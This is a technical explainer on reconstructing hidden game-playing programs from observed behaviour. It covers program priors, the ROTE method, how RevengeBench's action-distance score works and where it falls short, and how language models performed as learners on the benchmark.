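| Tit for tat | C, C, D, C | 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 | 9/11 |
| Grim | C, C, D, D | 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 | 1/11 |

"Always cooperate" gets round 3 wrong and grim gets round 4 wrong.

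To predict round 5, the learner combines the three programs' predictions. If the opponent cooperated in round 4, tit for tat and "always cooperate" predict C and grim predicts D. The probability of C is then (10/11 × 0.9) + (1/11 × 0.1), or about 83%.

The error rate determines how much each disagreement counts. Here, every move that one program gets right and another gets wrong multiplies the odds in favour of the first by nine. With an error rate of zero, one wrong prediction would rule a program out, which is the rule Engle-Warnick and Slonim used. The trace would not change the odds if the error rate were one half.

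A strict length prior can easily outweigh the evidence from a trace this short. If the program for tit for tat were four bits longer than the one for "always cooperate", its prior would be 16 times smaller, and "always cooperate" would still be ahead by 16 to 9. One character of ordinary program text takes eight bits, so tit for tat would need three disagreements in its favour to make up for one extra character.

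### ROTE: candidates from a language model

Jha and colleagues get their candidates from a language model. Their method, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), works as follows.

1. A language model may first turn the raw observations, such as coordinates on a grid, into a description of what the agent did. This step is optional.
2. The model writes a number of Python programs that could explain the trace, 30 in the main experiments. The prompt asks for short, fast programs that behave like finite automata and don't act at random.
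3. Each program gets a prior, which is the probability that the language model assigned to its text. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the prior is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens.
4. The system runs each program on the recorded observations. The action that the program predicts has probability 1 − ε, and each of the other actions has probability ε/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of available actions. Multiplying these over the trace gives the likelihood.
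5. Programs that explain the trace very badly make way for new ones. In the main experiments, the model replaced a program that predicted none of 20 actions correctly, with at most two attempts. This reweighting and replacement is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that approximate a probability distribution with a changing collection of weighted guesses.
6. The most probable programs then vote on the next action, with votes weighted by probability.

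The prior in step 3 is the product of the probabilities the language model assigns to the program's tokens. Longer programs therefore tend to have smaller priors, but a familiar loop lowers the prior only slightly because the model can predict most of its tokens. The model generates the program with the trace in its context, so the trace influences both the prior and the likelihood and in effect counts twice. For this reason, it isn't quite a prior in the usual sense.

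The method can only select from its candidate programs, as it would from a list written beforehand. However, a language model writes these candidates after seeing the behaviour, so nobody has to anticipate the right strategy. Rahmani and colleagues later adapted the approach for RevengeBench, keeping the best of five candidates.

### Predicting scripted agents and people

Jha and colleagues first tested ROTE in Construction, a grid world with walls and coloured blocks. An agent can move in four directions, stay put or interact with a block, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. They wrote ten agents by hand and recorded 100 runs of each. One weaves through the grid like a snake. Another patrols the corners but tries not to touch coloured blocks, so it keeps leaving the wall to go around them.

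The evaluation compared ROTE with three other methods. Behavioural cloning trained a neural network on the runs not set aside for testing. AutoToM used a language model to suggest what the agent might believe and want, then inferred which suggestions best explained its actions. The simplest method asked a language model for the agent's next action. All the language models were small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The table shows each method's best accuracy across these models.

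| What the method predicted | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents' next ten actions | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| Human players' next ten actions | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Language-model agents' next tool in Partnr | 54% | 33% | 5% |

ROTE also did better than behavioural cloning in all three settings, even though the cloned network was trained on many runs and ROTE used only the run in progress. The comparison with AutoToM is less informative. AutoToM scored exactly zero with two of the three language models, which suggests it wasn't working properly with them, and its best scores are close to chance.

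A prediction method could do well on patrols just by detecting that the agent repeats itself. Jha and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between ROTE's accuracy and repetition, which was 0.06 for repeated actions and 0.30 for repeated states. They describe both as extremely low, which is fair for the actions but less so for the states.

Ten people acted out their own interpretation of each of the ten scripts without seeing its code. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of such a run and predicted the next five actions. ROTE was about as accurate as these human predictors, and in a separate comparison on the scripted agents there was also no statistically significant difference. The people had some extra help because they first saw three other runs by the same agent. ROTE was better than people at predicting repetitive routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". People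 were better at predicting a clockwise patrol and tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Human-level accuracy is a modest standard here, since ROTE predicted only about a third of the human players' next ten actions correctly.

In a further test, ROTE was given 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour and then predicted the agent's next ten actions on a different map. It used the programs it already had, with their weights unchanged. Its accuracy was lower than on the original map but still higher than that of the other methods. This is some evidence that the programs captured rules such as "follow the wall" and not just a particular route.

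Programs also reduce the computing time needed for long predictions. ROTE takes longer than direct prompting to predict a single action, because the language model has to write 30 programs first. After that, ROTE only has to run them, whereas the other methods that use a language model must query it at every step. ROTE's computing time therefore grew far more slowly as the number of predicted steps increased.

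### Language-model agents in a household

Partnr is a simulator in which a robot does chores such as finding a plate and cleaning it in the kitchen. The robot sees only part of the house at once, and the simulator describes what it sees in text. The agents that Jha and colleagues recorded there were language models, so no short script had produced their behaviour. ROTE predicted one action in each run, just before the final one, and was right 54% of the time.

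However, the task was only to predict which of 19 high-level tools the agent would use, such as "pick" or "explore", and not which object it would pick up or which room it would explore. The researchers restricted the task this way because AutoToM needs a fixed list of actions. A program can do reasonably well on such a task without representing the chore. One of the programs that Jha and colleagues reproduce predicts "explore" whenever that tool is available. Otherwise it chooses among "pick", "place" and "wait" based on which tools are available and whether the agent is standing. The program also picks a target from the furniture and objects in view, but the target doesn't affect which tool it chooses. It contains no goal such as cleaning a plate.

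### Which parts of the method matter

Jha and colleagues also varied the parts of ROTE one at a time. Describing the trace in words before writing code made little difference in Construction, but in Partnr it reduced accuracy from 54% to 16%. Partnr's observations were already in text, and the summary probably left out details that the programs needed. Replacing bad candidates helped when there were few candidates and mattered less as the number grew. Using only the most probable program worked about as well as a vote among 30, so tracking uncertainty did little for accuracy in these tests.

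The choice of language model made a larger difference. On scripted agents, a 16-billion-parameter code model reached 48% with the standard prompt, while a general model of the same size reached 31%. Bayes' rule can't compensate if every program on the list is poor. Much stronger models are now available, so these figures are a poor guide to what the method could achieve today.

In another test, Jha and colleagues varied how strictly the programs had to take the form of an automaton. The standard prompt only asked the model to assume that the agent was one. In the strictest version, the model first had to list the automaton's states and transitions in words and then turn the list into code. The strictest version made little difference for scripted agents, which were automata. In Partnr it lowered accuracy from 54% to 44% with the code-specialised model. The model sometimes invented states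 that the agent couldn't be in, such as recharging a battery. They conclude that goal-directed agents with a limited view of their surroundings don't fit a strict automaton well. Their results with Llama, another of the language models, don't support this, since accuracy rose from 44% to 51%, although the difference was within the margin of error.

In this comparison, shorter programs were also associated with higher accuracy, even though the likelihood ignores length. This is consistent with favouring a length prior but doesn't test it, because the number of candidates also varied and nobody ran the same candidates with and without a length penalty.

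ROTE's candidates are supposed to be deterministic, which limits the targets it can represent. The noise term allows for occasional departures from a program, but it assumes they are equally likely in every situation. Semi-grim, however, always cooperates while the other player keeps cooperating, and retaliates with probability 0.6 once the other player defects. A deterministic program has to predict either retaliation or forgiveness, and with ε at 0.1, ROTE would give that prediction a probability of 90%. The prompt doesn't always prevent randomness, and one published program moves in a random free direction. But ROTE scores such a program on the move it draws, so even a program with exactly the target's probabilities would score lower whenever its draw differed from the observed move.

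## Action distance: how a reconstruction is scored

The methods described so far choose among candidate programs by comparing them with a trace. Researchers also need to grade the reconstruction the learner submits. In RevengeBench, Rahmani and colleagues grade it by *action distance*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far apart two actions are in the same situation. Identical actions have a distance of 0.

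### From single actions to a score

Suppose the target π passes through the states s₁, …, s_T in a match, and let π̂ be the reconstruction. The score for the match is the average distance between their actions,

D = (1/T) × Σₜ d(π̂(sₜ), π(sₜ)).

In the prisoner's dilemma, d can be 0 if the two moves are the same and 1 if they differ. D is then the share of rounds in which the programs disagree. In the worked example above, the opponent defected once and the target played C, C, D, C. Tit for tat has a distance of 0 on that trace. "Always cooperate" and grim each get one of the four moves wrong, so each has a distance of 0.25.

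A learner in RevengeBench normally works in five rounds and submits a program in each. The researchers run the program on states from 20 matches that the target played against different opponents, and average the 20 results. *D_min* is the lowest average from any round. To put it in proportion, they also compute D₀, the distance of the simple starter program that every learner begins with. The main score is the *distance reduction*,

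1 − D_min / D₀.

If the distance falls from 0.60 to 0.15, the reduction is 75%. A learner that matches the target on every tested state gets 100%, and one that never improves on the starter program gets zero or less.

Raw distances aren't comparable between games. As a baseline, Rahmani and colleagues drew five existing programs at random for each target and kept the closest, whose distance averaged 0.57 in Halite and 0.10 in RoboCode. A reconstruction with a distance of 0.10 would therefore be impressive in Halite but ordinary in RoboCode. Dividing by D₀ partly corrects for this, but it also makes the same improvement count for more when the starter program is close to the target. Lowering the distance by 0.05 adds 8 percentage points to the score if D₀ is 0.60 and 25 if D₀ is 0.20.

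### Why the target chooses the states

Only the target plays the matches. The reconstruction receives each state the target reached and returns the action it would take there, but this action does not affect what happens next.

To see why, suppose the target and its opponent both play tit for tat, and the reconstruction is the same program with a bug that makes it defect in round 5. In a match of 100 rounds, the target and its opponent always cooperate, so the reconstruction differs from the target once and D is 0.01. If the reconstruction played its own match instead, the opponent would defect in round 6 in response, the reconstruction would defect in round 7, and the two would alternate until the end. The reconstruction's moves would then differ from the target's in 48 rounds, although tit for tat would also have made 47 of those moves in the changed situation.

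Rahmani and colleagues give a further reason. If the states came from the reconstruction's own play, a learner could cheat, lowering its distance by writing a program that stays in situations where the target's action is easy to guess.

The distance can depend heavily on which program generates the states. An example is "always cooperate" and a player that defects in round 1 and then plays tit for tat, again with tit for tat as the opponent. If "always cooperate" is the target, the opponent never defects and the programs disagree only in round 1, so the distance is 0.01. If the other player is the target, it and the opponent take turns defecting, and "always cooperate" is wrong in 50 of 100 rounds. Rahmani and colleagues compare this to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which also changes when the two are swapped.

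### Five games, five distances

RevengeBench defines the action distance d separately for each game. In every game, a missing or invalid action has a distance of 1 from any valid action.

| Game | What an action consists of | Distance between two actions |
|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | One of four directions | 0 if they are the same, otherwise 1 |
| Halite | Commands to cells the player owns on a grid | Share of commanded cells on which they differ |
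| Poker | Fold, check, call, or raise by some amount | 1 between folding and anything else, otherwise the difference in commitment on a logarithmic scale |
| RoboCode | Five numbers that control a battle robot | Average difference, each as a share of the control's range |
| RobotRumble | A move or an attack, with a direction, for each unit | Average over units of 0, 0.5 or 1 |

For BattleSnake, Rahmani and colleagues considered a distance of 0.5 between neighbouring directions, such as up and left, and 1 between opposite ones. They rejected this measure because the same direction can be the best move or a fatal one depending on the board, so moves in neighbouring directions need not have similar results.

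In Halite, the number of cells that receive commands changes from turn to turn. The distance is the fraction of cells on which the two programs differ, out of those that at least one program commands. Suppose the target commands ten cells. The reconstruction gives seven of them the same command, one a different command, and two no command. It also commands two cells that the target doesn't. The programs differ on 5 of 12 cells, so the distance is 0.42. If the player owned 100 cells, dividing by all of them would give a distance of only 0.05, because the reconstruction would get credit for the many cells that neither program commanded. An explicit command to stay put counts as different from no command, so if the game treats a cell without a command as staying put, two actions with the same effect can have a distance of 1.

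The poker distance has to deal with amounts. A player who bets 90 chips where the target bets 100 has nearly understood the target, and one who folds has not. For actions other than folding, let x be the number of chips raised and S the number the player has. Checking and calling both count as x = 0. The player's commitment is

c(x) = log(1 + x) / log(1 + S),

and the distance is the difference between the two commitments. With a stack of 1,000 chips, c(100) is 0.668 and c(90) is 0.653, which gives a distance of 0.015. Other pairs of actions work out as follows.

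| One program | The other program | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Raises 100 | Raises 90 | 0.015 |
| Checks | Raises 10 | 0.35 |
| Raises 10 | Raises 60 | 0.25 |
| Raises 500 | Raises 550 | 0.014 |
| Raises 100 | Raises all 1,000 | 0.33 |
| Checks | Raises all 1,000 | 1 |
| Folds | Does anything else | 1 |

Rahmani and colleagues chose the logarithm because an extra 50 chips changes a small raise more than a large one, and because even the smallest raise should be clearly different from checking. The logarithm is less convincing for very large bets. Risking the whole stack instead of a tenth of it counts as a slightly smaller error than raising 10 chips instead of checking, and many poker players would disagree.

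RoboCode's five controls are the robot's speed, how far it turns its body, gun and radar, and the power of its shots. Their units differ, so the researchers divide each difference by the width of the control's range before averaging the five. Speed runs from −8 to 8, for example, so a difference of 8 is half the range and adds 0.1 to the distance.

In RobotRumble, a unit that moves or attacks in the wrong direction counts as 0.5. A unit that attacks when it should move counts as 1, because moving and attacking change different things in the game. A unit that only one of the programs commands also counts as 1. If one of four units is correct, one moves in the wrong direction, one attacks instead of moving and one is commanded by only one program, the distance is (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.625.

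### Accuracy, likelihood and shared openings

Exact-match accuracy, the share of actions the reconstruction gets exactly right, is simpler and needs no decisions about partial credit. In BattleSnake it equals one minus the average action distance, but in the other games it would hide most of the learner's progress. A Halite program that has an independent 0.99 probability of getting each of 100 cells right gets the whole action right only 37% of the time. A RoboCode program would have to match five numbers exactly.

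With ROTE's noise model, the likelihood from the previous section depends only on how many actions a deterministic program predicts correctly, so it ranks programs on a given trace in the same order as accuracy does. But for the same difference in accuracy, a longer trace gives a larger likelihood ratio. Suppose one program matches 900 of 1,000 moves in the prisoner's dilemma and another matches 910. Their distances, 0.10 and 0.09, are almost the same. With the same 10% rate of slips as in the worked example, the likelihood of the second program is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times that of the first. This is strong evidence that the second program produced the trace, if one of them did, even though the two imitate the target almost equally well.

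When Rahmani and colleagues adapted ROTE, they replaced the likelihood with the score −10D − 0.01c, where c is the length of the code in hundreds of lines. If we read this score as the logarithm of a probability, lowering the distance D by 0.1 multiplies a program's odds by about 2.7, however long the trace is. Adding a hundred lines of code lowers the score only as much as adding 0.001 to the distance, so the prior favouring short programs is very weak.

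Likelihood is the better measure if the target randomises. Suppose the target cooperates with probability 0.6 in every round. An exact copy that makes its own random draws will disagree with it in 48% of rounds, while "always cooperate" will disagree in only 40%. Action distance would therefore give the wrong program the better score. A likelihood calculated from the probabilities written in each program would score the copy higher, given enough rounds. RevengeBench avoids the problem because its targets are fixed programs that don't randomise.

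Another alternative is to let each program play by itself. In *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) measured how much random edits change a program's behaviour. Their programs control Karel, a robot in a grid world without opponents or chance. They start the original and edited programs in the same state, count how many actions the two sequences share before they first differ, and divide by the length of the longer sequence. In a match of 100 rounds, the tit for tat with a bug in round 5 would have a similarity of 0.04, because the measure ignores everything after the first difference. With the bug in round 97, the similarity would be 0.96. This avoids comparing actions from different situations, and it penalises early mistakes more, which makes sense because they have more time to cause trouble. However, it gives no credit to a program that makes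 one harmless mistake at the start and is right about everything else.

### Cases in which the average misleads

An average over all states gives little weight to a rare state, even if the match depends on it. Suppose a BattleSnake reconstruction plays as the target would on 199 of 200 turns but drives into a wall on the other. Its distance for that match is 0.005. If this happens in only one of 20 matches of that length, the overall distance is 0.00025, and with a D₀ of 0.60 the distance reduction is 99.96%. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that rare states may matter out of proportion to their frequency.

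One remedy would be to weight mistakes by how much they worsen the outcome. Earlier interactive methods for training an imitator ignored this information, and Ross and Bagnell (2014) developed a way to use it in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) considers learners that can't copy the expert everywhere, for example because a robot's body differs from a person's. Since such a learner has to make some mistakes, it must interact with the environment to find out which ones are especially harmful. A scorer could also let the reconstruction's action take effect and observe the outcome. But this requires a measure of how good an outcome is, and the score would depend on how much mistakes matter in the game as well as on how well the learner understood the target.

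The weights within an action are also a matter of convention. Rahmani and colleagues weight the five controls in RoboCode equally because they saw no principled reason to rank one above another. That is a reasonable default, but it means a reconstruction can be seriously wrong about the target and still have a low distance. For example, a reconstruction could copy every movement of the target but never fire, and so lose the robot's main weapon. If the target fires at a power of 1 out of 3, the distance on that step is only 0.067, and it can't exceed 0.2 even at full power.

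D_min overstates the learner's performance because the best round is chosen after the results are in, and part of this effect is luck. In Rahmani and colleagues' tests, a single program's distance varied from match to match with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so an average over 20 matches has a standard error of about 0.022. If a learner's five submissions all have a true distance of 0.20, and the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of the five measurements will be about 0.17. With a D₀ of 0.60, the learner would appear to have reduced the distance by 71%, when the true figure is 67%.

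Learners often make their programs worse in later rounds. Depending on the model, 16% to 55% of targets ended with a higher distance than in their best earlier round. In a small test with GPT-5 on BattleSnake and Halite, the average distance was 0.04 to 0.18 higher in the last round than in the best round. D_min is still a fair measure of the best program the learner wrote. But someone who uses the learner on an unknown target has to decide which program to keep, and can't look up afterwards which one was best. A stricter test would use one set of matches to choose the round and another to compute the score.

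The choice of opponents can matter more than any of this. "Always cooperate" and grim have a distance of 0 against any opponent that always cooperates. If the opponent defects in the first of 100 rounds, grim defects in the remaining 99 and the distance is 0.99. With 19 cooperators and one such defector among the opponents, the average is about 0.05, which would look like an excellent reconstruction. Action distance therefore depends on the set of opponents. RevengeBench draws them from 39 other programs for the same game, which are more varied than a group of cooperators but don't cover everything an opponent might do.

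### What a low distance guarantees

If the reconstruction has to play in the target's place, its mistakes can lead to further mistakes, as with behavioural cloning. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied how much damage this can do. Let ε be the probability that the reconstruction's action differs from the target's, averaged over the states that the target visits in a match of T steps. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a match, then

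J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + T²ε.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 10. The reconstruction would make an average of 0.1 mistakes per match on the target's states, so it leaves the target's path in at most one match in ten. In those matches, each of the 100 steps can add at most 1 to the cost. If a mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be at most Tε, or 0.1.

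Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the extra cost does grow with the square of T in some problems. The tit for tat with a bug comes close to the bound. It makes one mistake in 100 rounds, so ε is 0.01 and the bound is 100. If we count a cost of 1 for every round in which the players don't both cooperate, the target's total cost against another tit for tat is 0 and the reconstruction's is 96.

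The assumptions limit what this means for RevengeBench. ε must be at least the rate of disagreements, however small each disagreement is. BattleSnake's distance meets this condition, but the graded distances don't. With a stack of 1,000 chips, a poker program that always raises 90 where the target raises 100 has an average distance of about 0.015, but its ε is 1. A Halite program that gets one of 100 cells wrong on every turn has a distance of 0.01, and its ε is also 1.

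Even in BattleSnake, the bound is useful only if ε is below 1/T, because the total cost of a match can't exceed T. For a match of 200 turns, that threshold is 0.5%. The theorem also uses the true error rate, which the learner can only estimate. If the programs agree on 1,000 independent states, we can be 95% confident that ε is below about 0.003. For T = 100, that still allows an extra cost of 30. Successive states in one match aren't independent, so 1,000 of them would be weaker evidence.

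Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also give a better bound when the error rate ε is measured on the states that the reconstruction visits. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the target takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, which is 0.5 for u = 5 and the numbers above. When the target can't recover from a mistake, u may be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the earlier one. Measuring this error rate requires finding out what the target would do in the states the reconstruction visits, as in the DAgger method described earlier. The researchers who run RevengeBench could do that because they have the targets' code, but the learner can't.

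### When other players change their behaviour

The bounds above assume that the environment, including any opponents, responds by the same rules as when the target was playing. In a game, though, other players can change their strategy. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) shows that an imitator can then fail even if it matches the target exactly in every observed state.

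A mediator recommends actions to several agents, as an app does when it suggests routes to drivers. The learner imitates an expert mediator. The *value gap* is the most that any agent is worse off under the learner's recommendations than under the expert's when everyone follows them. A mediator's *regret* is the most that any single agent could gain by departing from its recommendations while the others follow them. The *regret gap* is the learner's regret minus the expert's.

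Tang and colleagues construct a game of H steps in which two agents share the same reward. The learner's recommendations match the expert's in every state the agents reach by following them, so the value gap is zero. One other state is reachable only if the first agent disobeys. There, the expert recommends actions that leave this agent nothing to gain by disobeying again. The learner recommends different ones, and by disobeying them the agent can collect a reward of 1 on each of H − 2 steps. The regret gap is therefore H − 2, or 98 in a game of 100 steps. More recordings of the expert wouldn't help, because the expert's recommendations never lead to that state.

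The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. Suppose the target is grim, the reconstruction is "always cooperate", and the trace comes from matches of 100 rounds against a cooperator. The distance is 0, and the cooperator scores 300 points against either program. By changing its behaviour, it could gain at most 2 points against grim, by defecting in the last round, but 200 against "always cooperate", by defecting throughout. Someone who trusted the reconstruction and defected against the real target from the start would score 104 points instead of 300.

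Tang and colleagues prove that the value gap and the regret gap are equal for a single agent in a fixed environment, so this problem doesn't arise there. With several agents, they find two conditions under which a learner can keep the regret gap small. One is that the expert visits every state with at least some probability β. Ordinary behavioural cloning then guarantees a bound proportional to 1/β, which can grow exponentially with the length of the game, though they give another algorithm that avoids this factor. The other is that the learner can ask the expert what it would recommend after any agent deviates. Simulating more games isn't enough, because a simulation doesn't show what the expert would recommend. A learner in RevengeBench can't question the target directly, but it can write opponents that deviate and watch how the target responds.

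## RevengeBench: rebuilding hidden game-playing programs

RevengeBench has 75 targets, 15 for each of its five games. Language models wrote all the targets and also serve as the learners. In June 2026, Rahmani and colleagues reported that twelve models reduced the starter program's action distance by 34% to 72%.

### Programs from CodeClash

The target programs come from *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), an earlier competition in which language models wrote programs to play games against each other. A tournament has 15 rounds. In each round, every model has up to 30 steps to edit its program, and then the programs play each other 1,000 times. The models can read the logs of those matches before they edit again, but they can't see each other's code. Eight models took part in 1,680 tournaments. Even the top-rated model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost every round against a program by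 a human expert.

| Game | Aim | Language | Lines of code in the targets (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | Outlast the other snake on a grid | Python | 139–443 (234) |
| Halite | Capture the most territory on a grid | C | 49–195 (86) |
| Poker | Win chips at no-limit Texas hold'em | Python | 85–359 (227) |
| RoboCode | Outscore the other tank | Java | 49–442 (125) |
| RobotRumble | Have more robots after 100 turns | JavaScript | 29–245 (74) |

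Rahmani and colleagues collected 14,891 program files from these tournaments. They left out a sixth game, Core War, because its actions can't be compared by action distance, and narrowed down the remaining 14,458 files in four steps.

1. They removed files that were too short, had invalid syntax or lacked a function that the game requires. Only 2,805 remained.
2. They grouped near-identical programs and kept the most complex one from each group.
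3. They chose 40 programs per game, spread across the models that wrote them and across three levels of complexity. Each program had to complete a match against itself, and a spare replaced any that failed.
4. The 40 programs played a rating tournament, and the 15 with the highest ratings became the targets.

The last step excludes programs that are too simple to be interesting, such as a poker player that always folds. Each target's possible opponents are the other 39 programs for the same game.

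This choice of targets may make the task easier for language models, because the targets are the kind of code that language models tend to write. GPT-5 competed in CodeClash, so it may have written some of the targets it had to recover. The files were also public, so newer models could have been trained on them. A strategy that a person devised might be harder to recover.

### How a run works

The learner starts with a simple program that can already play the game and has five rounds to turn it into a copy of the target. Each round works as follows.

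1. The software draws 20 of the 39 opponents, has the target play each of them, and saves the logs where the learner can read them.
2. It runs the learner's current program on the states that the target met. Wherever the two actions differ, it records the state and both actions in a list of mismatches.
3. The learner gets up to 30 steps. In one step it can read a log, run an analysis script or edit its program. Up to five times per round, it can also write a probe opponent and see how the target plays against it.
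4. The software scores the resulting program on matches held back from the learner, and the next round begins with new opponents.

A learner therefore sees 100 ordinary matches and has at most 150 steps. The scoring matches are new to the learner, but it has already seen most of the opponents in them. If each round's draw is independent, the learner has seen about 94% of the 39 opponents by the end of the fourth round. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the learner's program would predict the target well against a very different kind of opponent.

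The list of mismatches means the learner doesn't have to work out from logs what went wrong, which language models often neglect to do. In CodeClash, the models had detailed logs but no such list. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether anything a model had read or run could justify its edits. For every model outside the Claude family, GPT-5 found no justification in more than 65% of rounds. Many models read only the first lines of a log or only calculated their win rate.

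In one BattleSnake run, for example, GPT-5 started by examining the mismatches together with the full boards. It then wrote a probe snake that always picks safe moves in a fixed order, which makes the target's preferences easier to see. After the match, it sorted the target's moves by direction, position and the location of food to find out whether the target was heading for food. In one state, the target had moved up although a food-chasing rule suggested left.

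The deviation might have come from a tie between two moves. Snakes can't move diagonally, so the distance to food is the number of columns plus the number of rows between them. If the food is two columns to the left and three rows up, the distance is 5, and moving either left or up reduces it to 4. A rule based only on approaching the food allows both moves. GPT-5 therefore looked at a state where a horizontal and a vertical move both brought the snake closer. It arrived at the rule described earlier, which is to avoid unsafe moves, approach the nearest food, and break ties by moving vertically. It wrote this rule into its program and planned to check it against the next round's matches.

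Progress isn't always steady. In another BattleSnake run, GPT-5.4-mini started with a good hypothesis, replaced it with a worse one, and corrected the mistake by round 5.

### Main results

To compare models fairly, Rahmani and colleagues ran them all in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold (software that runs a model's agent loop). GPT-5 did best, with a distance reduction of 71.9%, and the top four entries were all above 68%. Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B reached between 52% and 60%. GPT-oss-120b came last with 33.8%.

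GPT-5.5 got the highest score, 83%, outside this comparison. It used OpenAI's Codex scaffold with high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Stronger models have come out since June 2026, so 83% is unlikely to be the limit.

| Game | Best result in mini-swe-agent | GPT-5.5, high effort, in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 78% (GPT-5) | 81% |
| Halite | 73% (GPT-5.4-mini) | 82% |
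| Poker | 82% (GPT-5.5, low effort) | 87% |
| RoboCode | 73% (GPT-5) | 74% |
| RobotRumble | 72% (three models almost level) | 89% |

Even a 78% reduction leaves many errors. GPT-5's BattleSnake programs chose a different direction from the target on 15% of turns on average. If such errors were independent, a program would match the target for ten turns in a row only about 20% of the time. But results varied widely between targets. GPT-5.5 at low effort removed at least 99% of the distance for 7 of the 75 targets, the most of any model.

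Target program length doesn't explain which games are difficult. Poker was the easiest game overall, although its programs are among the longest. RobotRumble has the shortest programs and the widest spread of results, from 72% down to 5% for Gemma 4 26B.

Spending more per target did not reliably produce better reconstructions. GPT-5.5 at medium effort cost $940 for all 75 targets, or about $12.50 each, and did slightly worse than GPT-5, which cost between $1 and $3 per target. Gemma 4 31B achieved about half of the possible reduction for 6 cents per target.

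### Comparison with programs that learned nothing

The starter program sets the zero point of these percentages, so their meaning depends on how well it plays. Rahmani and colleagues describe it as "simplistic but functional" in one place and as a random policy in others. Yang and colleagues, who supplied the starter code for CodeClash, describe it as a simple working strategy that players can submit unchanged. A program that works but picks its moves roughly at random would fit all these descriptions.

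The starter's distance can be roughly estimated from the published numbers. GPT-5's average distance in RoboCode was 0.08 after a reduction of 73%, so the starter's must have been about 0.08/0.27, or 0.30. The table gives such estimates, averaged over several models. It also gives results for the no-learning baseline described earlier, the closest of five random programs from the pool.

| Game | Starter (estimate) | Closest of five pool programs | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek v4 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
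|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Halite | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Poker | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| RoboCode | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| RobotRumble | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

A BattleSnake program that picked among the four directions at random would have a distance of 0.75, and the starter is only a little better. In poker, though, the starter is closer to the targets than the pool programs are. "Random" therefore seems a fair description of the starter in some games but not in others.

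Averaged over the five games, the four models in the table had distances of 0.15 to 0.23, compared with 0.35 for the pool baseline. These averages support Rahmani and colleagues' statement that all models substantially outperform the baseline. The statement isn't true of RoboCode, where the baseline's distance is 0.10 and only GPT-5 of the four did better. The other three had distances of 0.16 to 0.19, so their reconstructions were further from the target than an existing program that nobody had fitted to it. GPT-5.5 in Codex got 0.11 at low effort and 0.07 at high effort.

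The learners never saw the pool's code, so they couldn't have submitted a pool program. But in RoboCode, a pool program with a distance of 0.10 would have reduced the distance by about two-thirds. A model could therefore score 60% by writing a typical tank program, without learning anything particular about its target. Perhaps most competent tanks do similar things on most steps, such as sweeping their radar, and differ only occasionally. If we measured from the pool program instead of the starter, GPT-5's reduction would fall from 73% to about 20% in RoboCode but would still be about 80% in poker.

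It isn't entirely clear how the researchers calculated the baseline. In their detailed description, they keep the best of the five programs, but in a table caption they call the result an expected distance, which could mean an average over the five. An average would be easier to beat, so the three models' RoboCode results would look even worse.

A smaller discrepancy is that the definition of an action in Halite mentions ships, factories and build commands, while in the 2016 version that Yang and colleagues describe, a piece can only stay still or move in one of four directions. The distance formula works for either version.

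### How far to trust the rankings

Each model attempted each target only once, so luck could explain some of the differences between models. To measure how much scores vary between runs, Rahmani and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B five times on every target, with the same opponents each time. They summarise the results with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if most of the variation comes from consistent differences between targets, and close to 0 if repeated runs on one target differ about as much as runs on different targets.

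| Game | Intraclass correlation | Run-to-run standard deviation of the distance | Resulting standard error of a model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 0.85 | 0.028 | 4 points |
| BattleSnake | 0.81 | 0.098 | 4 points |
| RoboCode | 0.41 | 0.038 | 3 points |
| RobotRumble | 0.19 | 0.179 | 10 points |
| Halite | 0.07 | 0.206 | 7 points |

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that a single run per target is enough to rank models in poker and BattleSnake, but that the other three games need repeated runs. However, the intraclass correlation measures how well the scores distinguish targets, not models. It can be low just because the targets are about equally hard. This seems to partly explain the low value in RoboCode, where the targets' average distances differed little.

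The last column is a more direct guide to the rankings. It estimates how much a model's average over 15 targets would vary if we repeated the test, in percentage points of distance reduction. I divide the run-to-run standard deviation by √15 and then by the starter's estimated distance. By this measure, RoboCode is about as reliable as poker, and RobotRumble is the least reliable. The estimates assume that other models vary as much as Gemma does. They also use final-round distances, and the best round may vary somewhat less.

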